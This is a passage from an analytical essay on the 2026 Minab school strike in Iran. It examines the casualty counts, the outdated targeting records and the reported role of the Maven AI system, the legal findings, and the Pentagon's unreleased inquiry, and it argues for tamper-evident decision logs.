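The outside copy of the log's latest hash, which reveals any later change to earlier entries, is easier to arrange. Nobody can reconstruct a long log from its hash, so the hash does not have to be secret. A unit could send it every hour to an inspector general and a parliamentary committee, and an inquiry could use their copies to check the classified log years later.

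The inquiry would need members with security clearance who report to someone outside the chain of command. They could publish their findings on the warehouse strike, such as the software's failure to show the newer picture, without publishing the log or revealing the satellite's capabilities or an informant's identity.

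## The Minab school strike

The invented warehouse resembles a real target in Minab, a city in southern Iran. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed a primary school there and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and American targeting records still listed it as military. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry or the decision record, so much of what the public knows comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

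### The strike and the death toll

The strike came on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and the school's staff phoned parents to ask them to collect their children, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). One father drove away with his son and heard the explosions ten minutes later. Between 170 and 264 pupils were still at the school, according to Just Security, which reports that three missiles hit the compound. A UN fact-finding mission found that two cruise missiles hit the school itself, but the Associated Press could not verify the number.

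Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that the attack also hit at least six buildings in the adjacent base. NPR (2026) was the first to report that the strike appeared to be part of an attack with precision weapons. This suggests that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, and that planners had chosen the wrong building.

Sources give different death tolls. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead by name: 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 school staff and five parents. It puts the total between 157 and 168. The UN mission also reported 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Because these figures match exactly, the two counts may not be independent.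 O'Connor gives 156 dead, including 120 children.

Iranian figures are higher. State media settled on 168 dead, and Iranian officials have said 175. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, attributes a figure of 168 children and 14 adults to state media, but 168 may be the total number of dead rather than the number of children. The Airwars count is the easiest to check because it includes only identified people.

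### How the school stayed on the target list

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one enclosure. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Images from December 2025 show people apparently playing in the yard. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reports these details, citing CNN, in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (Yuan, 2026). The school's website carried dozens of photographs of its pupils.

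The American label stayed the same when the building changed. The main targeting database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In 2020, Congress's auditors flagged long-standing deficiencies in the system.

In 2019 an analyst noticed that the naval facility seemed to have become a school, and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the targeting database. Staff reviewed the site several more times without updating the entry, according to the Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises. An unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a similar account, and added that the people who developed the targets did not know the building was a school.

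In the weeks before the war, the list grew by hundreds of locations, according to a Washington Post report relayed in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI*, though it is unclear whether the school was one of them. Three unnamed sources told CNN that Pentagon leaders kept pressing for targets. Staff therefore updated the records of missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile threats first and left many lower-priority entries unchanged. Both databases indicated that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use, but senior commanders went ahead. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency".

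Maven's reported role in the decision became public in September, when Bloomberg published an account from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They said that military records still labelled the school a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven included it among its recommended targets for the first day. They also said some Central Command staff trusted such recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, an omission Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

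Somebody then approved the strike, but no public document gives the person's name, the time or the reasons. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, though EconoTimes notes that this was his own assessment. He may well be right, but a human decision could be anything from a careful review to a signature on a list of a thousand targets.

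### What each kind of record could add

The public knows most about the information that existed before the strike. Satellite images, the school's website and the analyst's note all indicated that the site was a school, but the database entry that Maven reportedly used did not. Nobody has disclosed what appeared on a reviewer's screen or which files the reviewer opened.

Reports differ on the age of the evidence. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, according to The Decoder, while CNN's sources described decade-old intelligence. A seven-year-old image would date from about 2019, three years after the fence appeared. A reviewer who opened it might have seen the fence and the separate entrance, so the image's age would not fully explain the mistake. A log with the image's identification number would show which image the staff used and whether anyone looked at it.

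The counterfactual test gives a clear result for the organisation as a whole. The building was a school, and the armed forces could have discovered this but attacked it anyway, so on that point their procedures did not respond to the facts. The test is inconclusive for the person who approved the strike. If the screen showed only a naval facility, a conscientious officer could have considered everything on it and still approved.

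There is no public record of the options Maven presented. They may have included a new satellite picture or a later strike, or only a choice of weapons. The no-strike list of schools, hospitals and similar sites should have protected the school, but Wes Bryant, who joined the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2024, told the Associated Press that staff knew the list was out of date. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut the office, which stopped its work on updating the list. An investigator would need the version in force on 28 February to find out whether the school was missing from it or someone had ignored an entry.

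The warnings are the most promising evidence about the commanders' own judgement, but only descriptions of them are public. Common Dreams, also summarising CNN, reports that senior officials received messages about the intelligence behind the target list. It is unclear whether a warning was attached to the school's own entry or covered the whole list. A commander who waived a general warning about hundreds of sites may never have thought about the school, whereas a warning on its own entry would have given them a specific reason to look again.

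The decision to update mobile threats first suggests that somebody weighed the warnings and allocated the limited staff accordingly. This was a form of judgement, since a launcher can move overnight and threatens American forces directly. But it was a judgement about categories of target. If nobody later asked whether each remaining building was still military, those buildings were approved without judgement on that point.

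The word "expediency" also comes from the sources. If a commander typed a reason for bypassing the warnings, it might have been more specific, such as that another team was checking the fixed sites. The original entry would show whether the commander gave such a reason, and an investigator could then find out whether the other team had checked them.

The times when a reviewer opened the school's case and decided on it are not public either, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the review took. The source of the deadline is clearer, because the building could not move and the United States and Israel had chosen the date of the attack. In a letter of 13 July, 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) pointed out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war.

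A rough calculation with invented figures suggests that a basic check was feasible. If an analyst needed five minutes to compare a target's label with the latest satellite picture, ten analysts could check 1,000 targets in a little over eight hours each. If each check took half an hour, 50 analysts would need ten hours each. The actual list may have been much longer, and some changes are hard to see from above. Still, over several weeks, a shortage of time seems a less likely explanation than a decision to spend the time on other targets.

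The analyst's note from 2019 is the best evidence of individual judgement in the case. The analyst noticed a specific fact, drew the right conclusion and wrote it down years before the strike. But the analyst may have had no part in planning the strike, and there is no public evidence that the person who approved it received the note. In a letter of 24 July, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and what review follows. The answers would help show whether the analyst used the wrong channel or had no better one.

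The investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, but only after everyone knew that children had died. Messages and typed entries from before the strike would be more reliable evidence of the approver's reasons.

The later reviews of the site resemble a test with a planted error, since the database held a wrong label and reviewers repeatedly passed it. This case doesn't show how often reviewers caught such errors. The public knows about this label only because they missed it, and the news didn't cover the schools and clinics they removed from the list. To estimate a catch rate, an auditor could compare the label of every fixed site proposed for the first day with a recent picture, count the sites that had changed use, and calculate what share of those the reviewers had removed before the attack.

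### Humans, AI or both

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) was the first detailed account of AI's role, and it concluded that AI was largely not at fault. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti that the base was probably a deliberate target (one that staff select in advance) from a list that people had compiled over decades. Analysts had overlooked changes in the satellite pictures, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can process far more information, and that even an internet search might have prevented the strike.

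That argument holds only if someone had connected Maven to sources such as the school's website, so that it could compare them with the label. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want automatic checks against services such as Google Maps, with any conflicts flagged for a person to examine. Larry Lewis, the former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI tools lack features for protecting civilians because armed forces seldom request them.

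Albergotti's article appeared on 18 March, before the investigators submitted their findings in April, and much of it describes how targeting normally works. It says reviewers usually check a target 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can ask for software to compare old and new images. The experts did not know whether anyone had done so at Minab. The Decoder reports similar uncertainty about target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip this check on the first day of a campaign, but this is an opinion about what should happen.

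The September account came from people closer to the inquiry and gave the software a larger role. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, summarises Bloomberg's findings as a chain of failures: old intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. The sources were again anonymous, and they had a possible motive to blame a machine, as Maven's defenders had to blame people. "Too much confidence" is a conclusion about other people's state of mind, and the sources' evidence for it has not become public.

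The two accounts are more compatible than the headlines suggest. People left the wrong label in the database, Maven used it to recommend the school as a target, and people accepted the recommendation. The accounts disagree about whether staff would have checked the school if the target had not come through Maven.

Lewis argues that whether anyone checks a decision afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine makes it. Software that copies existing military tasks can repeat their errors faster. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, adds that when a machine combines most of the intelligence behind a recommendation, a design flaw can easily have outsized effects. On this view, blaming only the analyst or only the software ignores how one error led to the other. The strike probably happened this way, but an inquiry still has to decide whether to fix the database,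 the software or the review.

The most useful missing record would be the log of the last human review of the school, including what the screen displayed and what the reviewer opened.

| What the log might show | Which account it would support |
|---|---|
| The reviewer opened recent imagery and took the school for a military building | Human error, as the former officials said in March |
| The reviewer opened the full database entry, which gave no sign of a school | Human error, mainly by those who failed to update the entry |
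| The databases' warning never appeared on the Maven screen | Human and machine errors that are hard to separate, because people designed the link that lost the warning |
| The reviewer opened nothing beyond Maven's recommendation | Over-reliance on AI, as the September sources said |

The last result would need a further check, because a hurried reviewer might open nothing for any target, whether it came from Maven or from a colleague. If the same staff opened the imagery for 70 per cent of the targets colleagues proposed and 20 per cent of those Maven recommended (invented figures), over-reliance would be a much better explanation than haste, provided the targets were similar. If the share was 20 per cent for both, Maven may mainly have increased the number of targets.

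A log showing when the site was first added to the list would be less decisive. Even if a planner had selected it in 2015, staff might have skipped the final check in 2026 because Maven had just recommended it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once directed Project Maven, holds the command responsible either way. He told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for failing to verify the intelligence. He had also warned in Albergotti's article that staff might rely too heavily on machine outputs.

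### The legal findings

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that the reported use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by directing an attack at a civilian building.

A criminal conviction requires a higher standard of proof than "reasonable grounds", as well as evidence about a particular person. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that gross failures to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness, and that the failure at Minab was so obvious that the staff could hardly deny having accepted the risk of hitting civilians.

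This is more convincing for some of the people involved than for others. An officer who received a label with no warning and never saw the 2019 note did not knowingly accept that risk. A commander who read that the data was stale and approved the targets anyway comes much closer to having done so. A criminal case therefore depends more on exactly what the warnings said and who received them than on the general finding that the intelligence was old.

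### The unreleased inquiry

Three unnamed sources told Cohen that within a week of the strike, the armed forces had completed the first two stages of the battle damage assessment, the standard review of a strike's results, and that these indicated that the United States was responsible. On 11 March, Reuters (2026) cited two sources who said that outdated targeting data may have caused the strike.

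The third stage, in which analysts examine all the relevant imagery and other intelligence, had not begun by early July because nobody had ordered it. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which also runs the targeting databases, almost always does this work. Cohen's sources called the omission unprecedented for such a notable strike. A US official replied that a separate investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace the third stage. The official also said the two could not run at the same time, which one of Cohen's sources disputed.

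The official's argument has some force, since the agency would have been reviewing a failure in its own databases. But the third stage would have produced a second record of what the imagery showed, which investigators could have compared with what the reviewers saw. The sources also said that Central Command had restricted the investigators' interviews to a few officers. If so, commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from the interviews.

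According to the sources, Pentagon leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when an assessment by the same agency contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites. The agency's director later lost his job. This motive would explain the missing review, but the claim comes from anonymous sources.

The investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. The US official said the later delay reflected the need to examine failures that went back years. By comparison, the Pentagon took less than a month to explain and accept responsibility for a drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

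Trump's public statements have not supplied the missing information. He first blamed Iran, then said he was unsure and promised to accept the Pentagon's findings, according to Hürriyet Daily News. In June he said, "I don't think it was us." In July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause, but suggested without evidence that images of missile fragments could be AI-generated. That suggestion could be checked against the metadata of the original images and the missiles' launch records.

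Senators have sought the Pentagon's findings through legislation and letters. A Senate defence bill would withhold much of the travel budget of Hegseth's office until the Pentagon hands over its unredacted civilian-harm investigations, including the one on Minab, according to the Associated Press article *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds* (2026). The 25 senators, all Democrats, gave the Pentagon until 20 July to provide the complete investigation, a public version, a plan to prevent a repeat, and a briefing. Kaine separately asked why the school had stayed on the list and who still had to sign off on the report.

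Neither letter asks specifically about Maven or for the log of the final approval. The complete investigation might cover Maven and include the log, but only if the investigators collected the log in the first place. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress had asked in March how far the armed forces used AI in the strikes, according to Albergotti.

On 13 October, Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for a release date. Two days later Bloomberg reported, again citing unnamed sources, that senior officials planned to hold the report back until after the midterm elections on 3 November. On 26 November, O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had still not released it.
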